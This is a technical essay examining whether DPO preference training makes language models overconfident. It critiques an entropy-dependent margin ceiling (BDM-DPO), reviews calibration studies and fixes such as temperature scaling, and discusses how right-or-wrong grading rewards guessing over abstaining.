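Ordinary uncertainty barely lowers the ceiling. In case A, the reference model gives Canberra a probability of 0.30 and Sydney 0.60. If one other token has the remaining 0.10, the entropy is 0.9 nats, and the ceiling is only 8 per cent below its maximum, because the formula compares a choice between a few cities with a choice among 32,768 tokens. A gap of 35 nats would still let Canberra become hundreds of trillions of times as likely as Sydney, or the reverse if the label were wrong.

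The ceiling also takes effect late. At a margin of 3.8, the gradient weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.02, so the method removes only the small updates that remain. Those updates can still add up over many passes, which fits the results on Mistral 7B.

| Passes | DPO: confident errors, accuracy | BDM-DPO: confident errors, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630, 47.6% | 1,591, 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409, 43.8% | 1,559, 47.6% |
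| 10 | 2,137, 42.9% | 1,480, 47.6% |

The ceiling reduced confident errors by 35.3 per cent after eight passes but only 2.4 per cent after one. A developer could get most of the benefit by stopping ordinary DPO after the first pass, since eight passes with the ceiling produced only 4 per cent fewer confident errors than that. The ceiling did protect accuracy when training ran too long, but calibration error still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten passes, even though confident errors became rarer.

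Some results are hard to reconcile with the formula. The team states that margins stay below $M_0$ during a single pass and that BDM-DPO therefore matches ordinary DPO. Yet after one pass the two methods had logit margins of 3.69 and 3.90. Either lower ceilings were already affecting some pairs or something else differed between the runs. BDM-DPO also gave almost the same number of confident errors at β values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, although the largest permitted gap falls from 76 nats at 0.05 to 19 at 0.20.

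There is little evidence that the ceiling needs to depend on entropy. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, the model made 140 confident errors before training, 153 after ordinary DPO, 142 with a fixed ceiling and 138 with the default entropy-dependent ceiling. The appendix lists this default as $M_0 = 3$ and $\gamma = 2$, which differs from the main text.

### From the reward margin to the logit margin

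The reward margin measures how far training has changed the odds between two given responses, while the logit margin is the gap in score between the model's top two next tokens. The case for the ceiling depends on the assumption that a growing reward margin makes the model more certain of its next token, which does not necessarily follow.

An appendix to *The Alignment Paradox* tries to connect the reward margin to the first-token logit margin. It considers a fact that the reference model has not learned, so the correct and hallucinated responses start with the same tiny probability. The reward margin then depends only on the policy's log-probabilities, and widening it always lowers the DPO loss. The appendix concludes that the logit margin must also grow without limit.

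That last step does not follow. The gap can grow because an improbable answer becomes even less probable, while the two most probable tokens stay the same, as in the earlier Reykjavik example. If both responses begin with "The", the gap can also grow without any change at the first token.

A second proof covers the step from the first token to the whole answer. In a short name, the later tokens are often nearly certain once the first is fixed, so the confidence of an answer with $T$ tokens is about $p_1^{1/T}$, where $p_1$ is the first token's probability. Under this approximation, which is reasonable for names, limiting the logit margin to 3.8 would not keep confidence below 0.95. A three-token name reaches that confidence with a first-token probability of 0.86, which a logit margin of 1.8 can produce, and a margin of 3.8 allows a probability of up to 0.978.

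The team also found that the logit margin stays near zero until roughly the last 15 per cent of the model's layers, then rises past 4. But the team selected answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, which for a one-token answer already requires a logit margin of at least 2.9. Confident correct answers followed the same path, so this pattern doesn't show what DPO contributes.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about factual training because its training pairs were general preferences, and only one test question overlapped with them. The eight-pass result shows that prolonged training on general preferences can increase a model's confidence in its answers about unrelated facts. Training on pairs of correct and hallucinated answers might have the same effect, or it might shift confidence towards correct answers, but the team did not test this.

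### Overconfidence with a small reward margin

DPO can cause overconfidence even when the reward margin stays small. Comparing it with ordinary next-token training helps explain why. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) measured a model's confidence by sampling many answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the share in the largest group. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did writing out reasoning before the answer, even in base models.

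Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration by the pretraining loss. If a model is 70 per cent confident on questions where it is right 60 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss. Pretraining should produce this correction if the model can easily learn it, and to learn it the model must be able to predict what kind of answer it is about to give. The researchers proved parts of this argument and treat the whole as a conjecture that their experiments support.

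The DPO loss has no such tendency at the usual values of β. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between ten similar questions, and the first of two candidate answers is right for six of them. Next-token training on the correct answers would give the first answer a probability of 0.60. If DPO instead starts from equal probabilities and trains on the same questions, always preferring the right answer, the formula for its optimum gives these results.

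| β | Reward margin at the optimum | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.9997 |

At β = 0.1 the model is 98 per cent confident in an answer that is right 60 per cent of the time. The reward margin is the same in every row and far below the ceiling of 3.8, so BDM-DPO would not prevent this overconfidence. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but the example shows that a modest margin in a training log does not guarantee calibration.

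Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe a similar effect called preference collapse, in which the policy favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. They suggest that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. If everyone prefers the correct answer in a single pair, the policy cannot favour it more strongly than people do. Preference collapse can therefore explain overconfidence on factual pairs only if the model treats different questions as similar, as in the example, or carries the tendency over from other data.

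### An experiment with correct and incorrect answers

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) provide more direct evidence about factual pairs. At Amazon, they trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on data from the same seven tasks. For four classification tasks, such as yes-or-no questions about a passage, each DPO pair contained the right label and a random wrong one. For mathematics and trivia, the dispreferred response was empty. They measured the model's confidence from its probabilities for the possible labels, or by asking it whether its own answer was correct.

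AUROC in the table is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised finetuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO lowered calibration error here, although much less than supervised finetuning did. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute this to better accuracy, and still conclude that DPO makes confidence less reliable because AUROC fell. Better accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because on trivia questions without supporting documents, calibration error dropped from 0.255 to 0.172 while accuracy fell by about one point.

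Almost all of the fall in AUROC came from the mathematics task, where it went from 0.773 to 0.629. The average AUROC hardly changed on the four tasks that paired a right label with a wrong one. DPO on correct and incorrect answers therefore doesn't necessarily increase overconfidence. However, the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, so the experiment can't show what DPO would do to a well-calibrated model. Even after DPO, the model gave most of its classification answers a confidence of almost exactly 1.

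### Restoring calibration

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one number chosen using a separate set of questions. This lowers overconfidence without changing the most probable answer. Xiao and colleagues compared it with a short round of supervised finetuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows calibration error on new questions from the same datasets.

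| Model | After preference training | Temperature scaling | Supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B (DPO) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| OLMo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B (DPO) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| Vicuna 7B (reinforcement learning) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

Finetuning also raised accuracy slightly, and the models' scores in general chat comparisons changed little. On a science test outside the training data, temperature scaling worked about as well as finetuning for the Llama model and better for Vicuna. Xiao and colleagues did not test free-form answers such as biographies, so the method may not help with them.

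Supervised finetuning doesn't always improve calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that finetuning on instruction data makes models overconfident, and reduced the problem by smoothing the training targets. The successful repairs used questions with known answers from the same tasks later used to measure confidence. Such data contain direct evidence of how often each kind of answer is right, which general instruction data may lack.

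Another approach is to use the base model, which is often still available and better calibrated. *BaseCal* (2026) estimates confidence from base-model signals in the tuned model's hidden states, without labelled answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) instead trains the model and its calibration settings together, to reduce overconfidence while preserving task performance.

DPO can also teach calibration if the pairs are about confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has a model state its confidence in each claim, then builds pairs by correcting confidence that does not match the facts. For example, if Sydney is the wrong answer, "Sydney, 20 per cent confident" would be preferred to "Sydney, 90 per cent confident". Both responses make the same claim, so a growing margin reflects only a change in stated confidence. *TUR-DPO* (2026) keeps ordinary preferences but weights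 each update by uncertainty. It reports lower calibration error than DPO, with the largest improvements among the most confident answers.

### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a different explanation for confident falsehoods. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent.

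Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining. Some facts, such as an ordinary person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. On this account, the base model can be well calibrated and still make errors, and later training teaches it to give wrong answers instead of admitting uncertainty. They also note that DPO has reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions.

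This explains why a model answers at all, but it doesn't fully explain the confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox*. The prompts asked both base and tuned models for only a name, so both had to guess, but the tuned models gave their guesses much higher probabilities. Right-or-wrong grading can also cause this increase. Suppose three answers have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of being right. A model that samples them in those proportions scores 0.34 on average, while one that always gives the first scores 0.40. Reinforcement learning with such a score therefore favours certainty as well as guessing.

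The Tülu checkpoints fit both explanations. Confident errors rose by 37 per cent in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program had verified. But they had already more than doubled during DPO, which trains the model on preferences between responses, not on a score for correct answers. Grading is therefore unlikely to account for the whole rise.

Experiments that change the reward show that grading affects abstention. *KARL* (2026) found that rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy but eliminated abstention, leaving many hallucinations. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), "I don't know" received the same reward as a correct answer. Qwen3 8B had rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To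 Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

All three experiments used reinforcement learning, but preference data create the same incentive when labellers prefer a detailed guess to "I don't know".
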